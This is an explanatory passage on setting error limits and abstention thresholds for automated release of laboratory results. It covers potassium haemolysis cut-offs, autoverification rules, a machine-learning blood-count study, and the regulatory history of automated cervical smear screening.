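Some models seem to have too little information for abstention to make them accurate enough. *Camera-based HbA1c estimation using remote photoplethysmography* tested software that estimates A1c from video. The 106 people in the test had an average A1c of 7.5%, where CLIA's limit is 0.6 percentage points, but only 49% of predictions came within even 1.0 point of the laboratory's result. The average error was 1.5 points, and guessing the development group's average for everyone would have reduced it to 1.3. The software put only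 one of the 23 people with an A1c of 8.5% or more in that range.

*Comparative evaluation of LDL-cholesterol estimation using machine learning algorithms and conventional equations* cites the 12% allowable total error goal for LDL cholesterol to support the reliability of the laboratory assay used as the reference. The same 12% could also serve as T for the model's predictions.

In *ECG for laboratory values* (2026), a model predicted potassium from the heart's electrical trace. The line relating its predictions to the laboratory's results had a slope of 0.1, so a patient whose potassium was 2 mmol/L higher got a prediction only about 0.2 mmol/L higher. Such a model makes its largest errors on patients with dangerous potassium levels, and there may be so few of these patients that the errors fit within an α of 5%. A laboratory testing an abstention rule for potassium should therefore count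 wrong releases separately for patients with dangerous levels.

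## Releasing blood results without human review

Laboratories already have an abstention rule for potassium that needs no estimate of confidence. It uses the haemolysis index, which measures how much haemoglobin burst red blood cells have released into the sample. Depending on the index, software reports the potassium result, reports it with a comment, or withholds it. With a larger set of such rules, software can release most of a laboratory's results without human review. Some of the cut-offs in these rules come from written limits on error, though laboratories disagree about which limits to use.

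### Two cut-offs for potassium

Potassium is about 23 times more concentrated inside red cells than outside them (*Determination of the Optimal Wavelength of the Hemolysis Index Measurement*), so even slight breakage of the cells, called haemolysis, raises the measured level. *Practical recommendations for managing hemolyzed samples in clinical chemistry testing* (Lippi, Cadamuro and colleagues, 2018), written for an EFLM working group, recommends two haemolysis cut-offs for each affected test. Below the lower cut-off, the laboratory reports the result as usual. Between the two, it adds a comment that gives the direction of the likely error and suggests a new sample. Above the upper cut-off, it withholds the result and asks for a new sample, deferring to a second test.

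The lower cut-off is the amount of haemolysis at which the average error reaches an analytical limit. Lippi and colleagues tell laboratories to take that limit from the manufacturer or from the Milan consensus. For potassium, a common choice is half the within-person variation.

The upper cut-off uses the reference change value (RCV), the smallest difference between two results from the same person that exceeds normal variation. Two results from a healthy person differ because the person's level varies (CVI, the within-person coefficient of variation) and because the analyser's readings scatter (CVA). The difference between two results has √2 times the SD of either one, and 95% of such differences lie within 1.96 SDs of zero, so

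RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVA² + CVI²)

In *Interferograms plotted with reference change value (RCV) may facilitate the management*, Uçar, Çat and colleagues (2022) calculated both cut-offs for a hospital in Istanbul. With a CVI of 4.1% and a CVA of 1.5%, the RCV for potassium is 12.1%, or about 0.5 mmol/L at a normal level. The analytical limit, half of the CVI, is about 2%.

They then had to find the amount of haemolysis that causes errors of these sizes. They drew two tubes of blood from each of ten volunteers and forced the contents of one through a needle ten times to burst the cells. By mixing each person's damaged and clean samples, they obtained known levels of haemoglobin. Potassium rose almost in a straight line:

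rise in potassium (%) = 0.30 + 7.51 × haemoglobin (g/L)

The line reaches 2% at 0.2 g/L and 12.1% at 1.6 g/L. The laboratory could therefore report potassium without comment up to 0.2 g/L, with a comment up to 1.6 g/L, and not at all above that. The analyser's manufacturer had advised against measuring potassium in haemolysed samples.

Chow's rule weighs only answering against abstaining, but a laboratory can also report a result with a comment. Lippi and colleagues defend this option, arguing that withholding a dangerously high or low potassium result because of mild haemolysis could delay urgent treatment. They advise against subtracting the estimated effect of haemolysis, because that effect varies too much between people.

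This variation is also a problem for the upper cut-off. At 1 g/L of haemoglobin, potassium in the Istanbul samples rose by 8.0% on average, with an SD of 4.7%. Because the cut-off comes from the average line, about half of samples at exactly 1.6 g/L will have a rise of more than 12.1%. If no more than 5% of samples at the cut-off may exceed the RCV, and the SD stays at 4.7%, the cut-off must drop to about 0.5 g/L.

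The RCV is also a generous limit on error, since it is meant to show whether a patient has changed. Suppose haemolysis raises a result by exactly 12.1% in a patient whose condition is stable. A doctor who compares it with an earlier, clean result has a 50% chance of seeing a "significant" rise, compared with 2.5% without haemolysis. However, Lippi and colleagues point out that the variation in critically ill people differs greatly from that in healthy people, and that limits which are too narrow would withhold results these patients' doctors need.

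### Why laboratories disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how large an error to allow. The Istanbul line gives a different cut-off for each of five error limits used or proposed for potassium.

| Allowed rise in potassium | Source of the limit | Haemoglobin cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | Half of within-person variation | 0.2 g/L |
| 5.6% | Total-error limit in the 2021 study by Ilardo, Lancien and Barthes | 0.7 g/L |
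| 7.3% | CLIA's 0.3 mmol/L, at a potassium of 4.1 | 0.9 g/L |
| 10% | Manufacturers' common default | 1.3 g/L |
| 12.1% | RCV | 1.6 g/L |

The table also explains the dispute over Roche's analysers described in the first section. Roche's haemolysis index is roughly the haemoglobin level in mg/dL, so Roche's cut-off of 20 is about 0.2 g/L, and the cut-off of 75 that Ilardo and colleagues accepted is about 0.75 g/L. These are close to the values on the line for limits of 2% and 5.6%.

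The guideline on interference testing recommends basing interference limits on total allowable error, according to *Cross-interference of hemolysis, icterus and lipemia*, but manufacturers' instructions commonly use an arbitrary 10%. In *Hemolysis index. Can we uncritically trust manufacturer declarations?*, Vrtaric, Miler and colleagues (2025) compared five manufacturers' instructions for 72 tests. Many of the instructions did not define significant interference, and only two manufacturers gave detailed figures for the size of the error.

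Laboratories disagree about whether to release results even when the samples are identical. Gidske, Aakre and colleagues (2019), in *Handling of hemolyzed serum samples in clinical chemistry laboratories*, sent the same haemolysed serum to laboratories across the Nordic countries. One sample contained about 1 g/L of haemoglobin, which raised potassium by about 7%, from 4.1 to 4.4 mmol/L, just inside the current CLIA limit. The effect was nearly the same on every make of analyser, yet the manufacturers' cut-offs for rejecting a potassium result ranged from zero to 1.25 g/L. Of the 122 laboratories that measured haemolysis automatically, 9 would have reported the result, 23 would have added a comment, 88 would have withheld it, and 2 did not answer. Among the 50 that answered and used the same Roche model, 8 would have released the result, with or without a comment, and 42 would have withheld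 it.

Gidske and colleagues then asked the laboratories to imagine that a doctor had telephoned to say that the sample came from a two-year-old with cancer and that drawing more blood was impossible. The number refusing to release the potassium result fell from 100 of 143 to 59. For a sample with a rise of about 14%, 117 laboratories would have withheld the result at first, and 91 would still have withheld it after learning that the patient was a man in the emergency department with chest pain. Under Chow's rule, a laboratory should be more willing to release a doubtful result when abstaining would do more harm. Many laboratories behaved that way, but a fixed haemoglobin cut-off cannot take the patient's situation into account.

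RCPAQAP, which runs proficiency testing in Australia and New Zealand, sent out a mildly haemolysed sample whose potassium was, on average, about 0.3 mmol/L too high (RCPAQAP, 2023). Some laboratories reported the potassium without comment and others withheld it. One comment was that the result could be up to 1 mmol/L too high, more than three times the average effect. A doctor who took that warning literally might disregard a useful result.

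Few laboratories seem to have tested the cut-offs they use. *European survey on preanalytical sample handling* (Cadamuro, Lippi and colleagues, 2019) included 1,160 respondents whose laboratories monitored samples for haemolysis and similar interference. Just over half used the manufacturer's cut-offs for each test, and only 39% of that group had verified any of them. Another 30% of the 1,160 judged samples only by eye.

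### The rules for releasing a result

Haemolysis is one check among several. Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry*, describes the rules at a Turkish university hospital. The software applies all of them together, and a result that breaks any rule goes to a specialist along with the name of the rule. These are the rules for potassium:

| Rule | When the software holds a potassium result |
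|---|---|
| Quality control | Recent results on control material break the laboratory's statistical rules |
| Instrument flag | The analyser reports a fault, such as a clot or carryover from another sample |
| Haemolysis and similar interference | The index exceeds the manufacturer's limit, or the analyser cannot measure it |
| Measurement range | The level is outside the range the method can measure |
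| Critical value | The level is dangerous, so staff must tell the doctor |
| Consistency | Other results suggest contamination or delay, for example potassium above 7 mmol/L with low calcium |
| Comparison with the last result (delta check) | The level has changed by more than 14.4% from a result in the past 90 days |
| Range limit | The level is outside the reference interval, the range expected in healthy people |

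The consistency rule catches chemistry samples contaminated with a potassium salt of EDTA, which some blood tubes contain to stop clotting by binding calcium. Even a little of it raises the potassium result and lowers the calcium result. The software can detect this pattern even when neither result is impossible on its own.

The delta check uses the RCV as it was designed to be used, to compare two results from one patient. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original software at a Shanghai hospital instead used allowable total error, with limits from CLIA or the Chinese government. Those limits don't allow for ordinary changes in the patient between blood draws, so software that uses them can hold back correct results.

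Under Çinpolat's range limits, the software releases results for most chemistry tests if they fall within the reference interval widened at each end by the total allowable error, which the laboratory took mainly from CLIA and from biological variation. It doesn't widen the interval for potassium or sodium. Although the rule uses a published error limit, it doesn't estimate the error in any particular result. Suppose a patient's true potassium is 3.2 mmol/L, which is low, and haemolysis raises the measured value to 3.6, which is normal. The rule would release that result but hold a correct result of 5.8 from a patient with kidney disease. Holding unusual results can still be sensible, because a specialist may need to act on them, but it is a poor substitute for measuring how reliable each result is.

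Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022), in *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, ran about two million results through sets of rules that differed only in their range limits. The software released 77% of results with plain reference ranges, 83% with those ranges widened by the total allowable error (TEa), and 85% with limits spanning the central 96% of the hospital's own past results. Using past results this way guarantees that the range rule will pass most results, whether or not they are right.

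Coverage also depends on whether the laboratory counts results or tubes. In Çinpolat's hospital, the software released 71% of individual results, but it released every result for only 21% of tubes. If each result had an independent 71% chance of release, a tube with five tests would have all its results released only 18% of the time. A laboratory that wants to know how many reports its specialists can leave unopened should therefore use the figure for tubes.

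### Counting the wrong releases

Pass rates don't measure how many results the software released wrongly. To count those, someone has to judge which results it should have held, and experts disagree. Ünlü Gül and colleagues gave seven reviewers the same 328 reports, 255 of which the software had released. One reviewer would have held 6 of the released reports and another would have held 45, so the software's selective risk was about 2% by the first reviewer's judgment and 18% by the second's.

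Zhu and colleagues judged the software against the decisions of a panel from 20 Chinese hospitals. At least two experienced technologists had to agree on each of 20,996 reports, and the panel then approved the decision. The original software released 49.5% of the reports, and 2.0% of those were wrong releases by the panel's standard (the selective risk). A new version set its ranges, including the delta check limits, from past results and reorganised the rules. It released 73.9% of the reports, and its selective risk was 2.8%.

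The increase in risk looks small because it is averaged over all released reports. The new version released 5,117 more reports than the old one and wrongly released 239 more, or about one for every 21 extra reports. That rate, 4.7%, is well above the new version's average of 2.8%. A laboratory deciding whether to switch should weigh the higher rate against the review time it would save.

### What the standards require

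The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) publishes the main guidelines on autoverification. *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (AUTO10, 2006) explains how to design, build, test and maintain the rules, and tells laboratories to adapt them to their own patients. It does not cover rules and limits for individual tests. *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (AUTO15, 2019, reaffirmed 2025) adds guidance for particular branches of laboratory medicine.

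The 2012 edition of ISO 15189 required the laboratories it covered to review results against quality control, earlier results and any clinical information before releasing them. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, report that both this edition and item GEN43875 of CAP's accreditation checklist require laboratories to verify that autoverification works before they use it. Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić, in *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*, report that the 2022 edition requires accredited laboratories to validate autoverification and assess its risks to patients.

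These requirements make a laboratory show that its rules work as intended, but they don't set a maximum rate of wrong releases. A developer can cite them as a reason to test an abstention threshold, but will need another source for the target error rate.

Checking the rules is still worthwhile. When Jin and colleagues tested 833 rules at a Chinese laboratory company, they deleted 51 that did not run correctly. Human error caused most of the failures. For example, a letter in the wrong case stopped a rule from giving its warning. They also report more than 3.5 million automatic releases without a clinical complaint, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because a doctor who receives a wrong but plausible result may have no reason to complain.

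### Blood counts at a Thai hospital

A machine-learning model can replace the fixed rules with a score and a threshold. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) tested this on 63,201 complete blood counts that a hospital in southern Thailand ran in 2024. A complete blood count measures haemoglobin, counts red cells, platelets and white cells, and gives the percentage of white cells that belong to each of five types.

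They first had to define which results a person should review. They called a result "non-verifiable" if the sample contained immature white cells, atypical lymphocytes, or clots or clumps of platelets, or if the analyser's percentages of white cells differed too much from a manual count. They took the limits on bias from a CLSI guideline on blood analysers: 5% for neutrophils, 12% for lymphocytes, 26% for monocytes, 29% for eosinophils and 42% for basophils. These limits reflect the state of the art, which is the lowest-ranked source of limits in the Milan consensus.

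These limits largely determined what the models learned. Of the 19,540 non-verifiable results, 18,703 broke at least one limit, and the other 837 were non-verifiable for other reasons.

The limits may not suit single samples, because bias is an average over many measurements and a single manual count also varies by chance. If a technologist counts 200 white cells from a patient whose true neutrophil share is 60%, the counted share will differ from the true one by more than 3.5 percentage points about a third of the time by chance alone. Some results were probably labelled "non-verifiable" because the manual count was inaccurate, and no model could learn to predict those from the analyser's data.

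The study trained three kinds of model on 80% of the results and tested them on the other 12,641. The best was XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs included the blood-count values, the analyser's warning flags and internal signals that laboratories do not normally report.

Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol set each model's threshold by recall, the share of non-verifiable results that the model holds back. They chose the recall targets of 95% and 97.5% themselves rather than taking them from a standard. A published limit on the size of an error helped define a bad result, but they had to decide how many bad results the model could miss. A developer who turns a total allowable error (TEa) into an abstention rule has to make the same decision.

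Recall does not tell a doctor how often a released result is wrong. The study's percentages make it possible to reconstruct the counts, give or take one or two, and from those the coverage and selective risk:

| System | Results released | Coverage | Wrong releases | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's existing rules | 4,409 | 35% | 432 | 9.8% |
| XGBoost, 95% recall | 7,308 | 58% | 194 | 2.7% |
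| XGBoost, 97.5% recall | 6,118 | 48% | 97 | 1.6% |
| Decision tree, 97.5% recall | 3,568 | 28% | 72 | 2.0% |

At the 95% target, XGBoost released far more results than the hospital's rules did and made fewer than half as many wrong releases. The single decision tree shows why recall can mislead. It held back 98.2% of non-verifiable results, more than XGBoost did at either setting, and made 72 wrong releases to XGBoost's 97. But it released so few results that a larger share of its releases were wrong.

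The comparison with the hospital's rules somewhat favours the models. The rules hold a count for reasons such as a haematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells take up) below 36%, which is common in hospital patients and doesn't mean that the count is wrong. They also weren't designed to predict disagreement with a manual count, while the models were trained to do exactly that. XGBoost's advantage might shrink if experts judged the results differently, as the reviewers did in the Turkish and Chinese studies.

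The same recall can also produce different selective risks in different groups of patients. About 57% of the samples from hospital wards were non-verifiable, compared with 21% of the others. If XGBoost performs equally well in both groups at the 95% target, about 7.4% of the results it releases for ward samples would be wrong, compared with 1.6% for the other samples. The study does not report results for the two groups separately, and performance could well differ between them. A laboratory would need to check the error rate in each group before using one threshold for both.

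An earlier biochemistry study had a much higher pass rate. According to Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, Wang and colleagues (2021) built an ensemble of machine-learning models that passed 89.6% of reports with very few false negatives and produced nearly 80% fewer invalid reports than a rule-based system. If "invalid" means held for review, the rules must have held about half of all reports, about as many as the original software in Shanghai did.

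Coverage depends on how many results need review, so the figure of 89.6% doesn't show that the ensemble was better than XGBoost. A perfect system could have released only 69% of the blood counts in the Thai data, but 91% of the reports that Zhu and colleagues' panel judged, which were mostly biochemistry. A fair comparison would require running both models on the same reports and counting wrong releases by the same definition.

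### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A laboratory that has decided on a maximum selective risk can let an algorithm find the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a method called selection with guaranteed risk. The user supplies a trained model with a confidence score, a set of labelled cases that the model did not train on, a target error rate and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The algorithm then works as follows:

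1. Rank the labelled cases by confidence and try the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the cases above the threshold, n, and the errors among them, x.
3. Calculate an upper bound, b, on the true error rate. This is the rate at which x or fewer errors in n cases would have a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds the search will try.
4. If b is below the target, try a looser threshold, which increases coverage. If not, try a stricter one.
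5. Halve the remaining range each time. After k steps, keep the threshold with the largest coverage among those that met the target.

Step 3 uses the lower tail of the binomial distribution. In symbols, b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, summing over j from 0 to x

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. With no errors and a single threshold, the left side reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ. That is the calculation behind the 59 error-free cases in the first section, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 5%.

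Dividing δ by k corrects for testing several thresholds during the search. With enough thresholds to choose from, one of them will look good by luck, so each must pass a stricter test. Because the search halves the range each time, it needs few steps even for a large data set. In a test on photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while the model answered almost 60% of cases. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five.

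For the blood counts, an "answer" is a released result and an error is a non-verifiable result that the model releases. Results that the model holds unnecessarily reduce coverage but do not count as errors. With 12,641 test results, the search takes 14 steps. For a δ of 5%, the two XGBoost thresholds in the study give these bounds:

| XGBoost threshold | Coverage | Observed selective risk | Bound if these were the only two candidates | Bound with the 14-step search |
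|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall | 58% | 2.65% | 3.05% | 3.20% |
| 97.5% recall | 48% | 1.59% | 1.93% | 2.07% |

If the laboratory accepts a selective risk of 2%, the 95% threshold fails under either bound. The 97.5% threshold passes if the laboratory chose only these two candidates in advance, but narrowly fails under the full search. The algorithm would then select a slightly stricter threshold and release a little less than 48% of results. With a target of 2.5%, the 97.5% threshold would pass, and a looser one might too. With a target of 1%, both would fail by a wide margin.

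The correction matters here because the study may have chosen its thresholds on the test results. XGBoost's recall was 95.04% and 97.52%, within about one result of each target, which would be surprising if the thresholds came from other data. If the study did use the test results, the observed risks are slightly too low, and the bound corrected for searching is safer to use.

Moving from the stricter XGBoost threshold to the looser one releases 1,190 more results, of which 97 (about 8%) are wrong. By Chow's rule, releasing them makes sense only if reviewing a result is more than about 8% as bad as releasing a wrong one. A laboratory with very few technologists might judge that it is, but another might decide that a few minutes of a technologist's time matter less than that and keep the stricter threshold, even though the looser one has an average risk of only 2.7%.

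The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are independent and that future cases come from the same population. Repeated samples from one patient are not fully independent, and a new analyser or a different mix of patients can change the population. Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average risk across all samples. At the 97.5% threshold, if performance were equal in both groups, the selective risk would be about 4.5% for ward samples and 0.9% for the rest, so a laboratory could meet an overall target of 2% while missing it badly on the wards. The laboratory could instead run the algorithm separately on the roughly 3,600 ward samples in the test set, but the ward threshold would probably have to be much stricter, and technologists would review more of the results from the patients who are most often seriously ill.

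## Cervical smears that a machine may file without a human look

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a machine to report some cervical smears as negative without anyone looking at the slide. The approval limited how many slides the machine could report this way but did not set a maximum error rate.

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist searches the slide under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or could become so. A modern slide holds 5,000 to 100,000 cells, and an abnormal slide may contain very few abnormal ones. FDA's *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994) estimated that US laboratories read over 50 million smears a year and found about 2 million of them abnormal.

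### How people read smears

Under CLIA, one person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. An eight-hour day leaves just under five minutes for each slide. This limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a target. Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), on standards for laboratories in New York State, has a stricter limit of 80 cervical slides, or six minutes each. FDA advice is to count a slide as half a slide toward the limit if a person looks only at fields that a machine has picked out.

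A laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases that its cytotechnologists called negative, under the regulation reproduced on OMB.report. This catches few mistakes. In a study described in an FDA article, cytotechnologists rescreened a random 10% of more than 4,000 slides that they had called normal and found about one in ten of the missed abnormalities, as expected from rechecking a tenth of the slides.

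A pathologist must confirm every slide on which a cytotechnologist reports abnormal cells, or even just reactive changes such as inflammation. A false positive therefore gets a second reading before the result reaches the patient, while most false negatives do not.

Everyone who reads smears must also take a proficiency test each year, usually on ten slides. Three pathologists must have agreed on the answer to each slide, and a biopsy must have confirmed any precancer or cancer. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Cytology; gynecologic examinations*, gives these points for each answer, with the cytotechnologist's score first and the pathologist's second:

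| Correct answer | "Unsatisfactory" | "Normal" | "Low-grade" | "High-grade" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory slide | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Normal or benign | 5 / 5 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Low-grade lesion | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 5 |
| High-grade lesion or cancer | 0 / 0 | −5 / −5 | 10 / 5 | 10 / 10 |

The pass mark is 90%. A candidate who calls one high-grade lesion normal loses 15 points, and so fails with 85 even if the other nine slides are right. A cytotechnologist can raise two false alarms and still pass, and a pathologist can raise one. Candidates who fail take a second set of ten slides and then, if necessary, a set of 20. In the set of 20, a correct answer scores 5 points and a missed high-grade lesion scores minus 10, so one miss again limits the total to 85. After a third failure, the candidate must stop reading smears and complete at least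 35 hours of training.

These points imply a threshold because, as in Chow's rule, they penalise the two errors unequally. Suppose a cytotechnologist thinks a slide is either normal or high-grade, with probability q of high-grade. Answering "normal" earns 10 − 15q points on average and "high-grade" earns 5 + 5q, so "normal" is the better answer only when q is below 25%. For a pathologist, the threshold is 40%. "Unsatisfactory" is never the best answer to this kind of doubt, so the scoring gives a reader no reason to abstain. A screening programme could not use such a lax threshold, because so small a percentage of the women screened have high-grade disease that a reader could meet it by calling every slide normal.

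Human readers also miss a good deal in practice, though nobody is sure how much. *New Tests for Cervical Cancer Screening* cites an estimate of zero to 29.7% for the false-negative rate of smears taken under optimal conditions.

### AutoPap's two applications

The company NeoPath built a machine called AutoPap to reduce these misses. The FDA approved the first version in September 1995 (FDA, 1996). That version rescreened slides that people had already called normal and picked out the 10–20% most likely to be abnormal so that people could look at them again.

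NeoPath then sought permission for the machine to replace people on the third of smears that were easiest to classify as normal. The Roanoke Times reported that the company had studied 700 specimens and found that people missed 173 abnormal ones while the machine missed 37. Those specimens cannot have been a routine sample, because only about 4% of US smears were abnormal. A sample with so many human errors was likely to favour the machine.

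The FDA's advisory panel recommended against approval in September 1996. Its members thought NeoPath had not shown that AutoPap was as good as people at finding precancer, the stage at which treatment can prevent cancer. The chairman, Timothy O'Leary, pointed out that an error rate of 1% or 2% across 60 million smears a year would be "a whole lot of additional mistakes". A 1% rate would mean 600,000 a year. The panel asked for prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary human review, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*.

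NeoPath returned in August 1997 with prospective data on about 31,500 slides, according to Medtech Insight's *In Brief*. Reports of the later approval, such as Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, describe a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories.

Wilbur, Prey and colleagues (1998), in *The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology*, compared AutoPap-assisted screening with normal practice. In normal practice, a cytotechnologist read each slide and a random 10% was rescreened. AutoPap then ranked the same slides. The laboratories filed roughly the lowest-ranking 25% as normal, and cytotechnologists read the other 75% knowing each slide's rank. The highest-ranking slides, about 15%, had a second reading. Reviewers determined the right answer where the two methods disagreed. AutoPap-assisted screening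 found more of the abnormal slides, including those with low-grade lesions or worse, and raised fewer false alarms.

AutoPap's route needs about 90 human readings per 100 slides, compared with about 110 in normal practice. With the machine, people spent less time on the slides least likely to be abnormal and more on those most likely to be.

That makes the result good evidence for the whole arrangement but weaker evidence for the filing, because better second readings could have offset lesions missed in the filed quarter. Reviewers examined only disagreements, so a filed slide that the cytotechnologist had also called normal got a second human look only if it was in the random 10% rescreen.

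The panel voted 8–0 on 28 January 1998 for approval of AutoPap with conditions, The Gray Sheet reported. The FDA approved the machine on 5 May. Under the approval statement, in Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, AutoPap may identify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review and must send at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories may not use it on slides they have designated "high risk".

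A later version for slides made from cells suspended in liquid won approval in 2001, and the machine became the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) describes how the machine scans a slide, scores each field of view on its single cells, cell groups and thick clumps, and combines these scores into one between 0 and 1 for the whole slide. The laboratory can report slides below a threshold as negative and archive them.

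### A limit on coverage

AutoPap was a selective predictor that could only label a slide "negative" or defer it to a cytotechnologist. The approval capped its coverage at 25% of slides but set no maximum selective risk, which here is the share of filed slides that come from women with disease.

A cap on the share of slides the machine may file still limits the harm. Suppose a laboratory processes 10,000 slides, 150 of them from women with high-grade disease, and the machine files 2,500. If it ranked slides no better than chance, the filed slides would include, on average, about 38 of the 150, or a quarter, and any skill would reduce that number. A threshold on a confidence score sets no such limit, because a badly overconfident model could file almost every slide.

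When more of the women screened have disease, the machine files more diseased slides without human review, even if it files no more slides overall. The ban on high-risk slides addresses this risk, which the cap does not.

The 25% cap came from NeoPath. Its chief executive, Alan Nelson, told The Dark Report (1998) that the company had made "a strategic decision" not to ask for the highest rate it thought AutoPap could handle. At 25%, it could show that the machine was superior. Nelson expected to win approval for higher rates as the algorithms improved, but the limit was still 25% when Pantanowitz and colleagues described the machine eleven years later.

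The FDA's approval statement does not explain the 25% cap or give a tolerable rate of missed disease. In its 1994 guidance, the agency warned that with so many tests a year, small differences in a device's performance could have major consequences. It also treated research on archived smears as feasibility work only. It acknowledged that laboratories cannot practically biopsy large numbers of women whose smears look normal, which makes the error rate among filed slides very hard to measure. The FDA had evidence that the whole system did better than existing practice at 25%, but not at any higher figure, so the cap is best read as the limit of what NeoPath had tested.

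### The Manchester trial

The best evidence on the filed slides came from England more than a decade later. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) included 72,837 women screened in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. The trial randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading alone and 48,271 to a paired arm, in which staff read every slide both manually and with a machine's help. The worse of the two results determined each woman's follow-up. Women had a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, if their result was high-grade, or if it was low-grade and they tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer.

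Both machines in the trial guided a person to suspicious fields on the slide, but only FocalPoint also marked some slides "no further review". It marked 22% of its slides this way, and they included 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2+ (moderate or worse precancer, including cancer, found on biopsy). Staff in the paired arm also read every slide manually, so the trial could find disease that a laboratory relying on FocalPoint would have missed.

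How often did a filed slide come from a woman with disease? Kitchener and colleagues' summary gives 707 cases of CIN2+ in the 48,271 paired slides, for both machines together. If the rate was the same for FocalPoint's slides, then

disease rate in filed slides = 0.031 × (707 / 48,271) / 0.22 ≈ 0.21%

or about one slide in 485. The rate for all slides was 1.5%, and for those that FocalPoint did not file it works out at about 1.8%. A filed slide was therefore about seven times less likely than the average slide to come from a woman with detected CIN2+. Random filing would have lost 22% of the cases instead of 3.1%.

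If FocalPoint handled half of the paired arm, the 3.1% is only about 11 cases among roughly 5,300 filed slides, so the 95% confidence interval for the disease rate is wide, from about 0.1% to 0.4%. The true rate is likely to be higher than the detected one, because a woman whose abnormal cells were missed by the manual reader was not sent for colposcopy, and her disease was not counted. If manual reading missed a fifth of the disease in filed slides, the true rate would be 0.26%.

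Whether one missed case in 485 filed slides is tolerable depends on what else the reader could do with the time. At CLIA's maximum of 100 slides a day, filing 485 slides saves one person about five days' work but misses one case of CIN2+ that manual reading would have found. Some of those lesions would disappear without treatment, and the next screening round would catch others. If US laboratories had filed a quarter of 50 million smears a year at Manchester's rate of one in 485, they would have filed slides from about 26,000 women with CIN2+ each year. That figure does not subtract any extra cases found by better-directed second readings.

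Kitchener and colleagues thought the filing was "very reliable", and more so for routine screening slides alone. They still advised against automation, mainly because of abnormalities missed on the slides that people did read. Across both machines, automation-assisted reading found 92 cases of CIN2+ for every 100 found manually (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.95). For CIN3 or worse, it was 5% less sensitive than manual reading. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the abnormal cells to a person, who failed to recognise them.

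Staff could read 60–80% more slides a day with the machines, but the cost per case of CIN2+ was almost the same, at £2,892 with automation and £2,838 without. The small improvement in specificity did not matter clinically. The readers found machine-assisted work more monotonous and preferred reading manually.

The trial's results thus counted against guided human reading and were fairly favourable to filing without a human look. Using "no further review" saved money even after the cost of the equipment. Kitchener and colleagues suggested that it could reduce staff time even if laboratories kept some quick manual review of filed slides as quality control.

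### Genius, which files nothing

Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which the FDA authorised on 31 January 2024, by contrast requires a person to review every case. A scanner makes a digital image of the whole slide, and a neural network picks out the cells that seem most relevant. The system displays these in five rows of six images, with six more available in each row. According to the FDA's decision summary, in Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*, users must always review the entire gallery before giving an interpretation, and must examine the glass slide under a microscope if they are still uncertain.

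In selective prediction terms, Genius has zero coverage because the algorithm never reports a result. It directs a person's attention, and the person, not the algorithm, defers to a second test.

Hologic compared the system with manual reading on 1,994 slides from four sites:

| Slides with this finding or worse | Sensitivity with Genius | Sensitivity by microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Low-grade lesion | 89.1% | 84.7% |
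| Atypical cells that could be high-grade | 87.8% | 79.6% |
| High-grade lesion | 81.5% | 74.0% |

Specificity was slightly lower with Genius. These figures are more encouraging than Manchester's 0.92, but the studies used different reference standards. Hologic's study compared readers' results with an agreed reading of the slides, while MAVARIC counted disease found on biopsy.

A smaller test gives only weak support for letting the system file slides whose galleries contain no abnormal cells. Three cytotechnologists repeatedly reviewed the galleries for 30 abnormal slides and found at least one abnormal cell every time. For five normal slides, they found no abnormal cells in 84% of their reviews. But people, not the algorithm, judged the images, and zero failures in 30 slides is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

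### Practice in 2026

The machine that filed slides seems to have largely left the market. *BD FocalPoint*, an entry in AccessGUDID, the US government's database of medical devices, lists a model of the Slide Profiler as no longer in commercial distribution. The entry for the FocalPoint GS Review Station, where a person reads the fields that the machine selects, still lists it as in commercial distribution.

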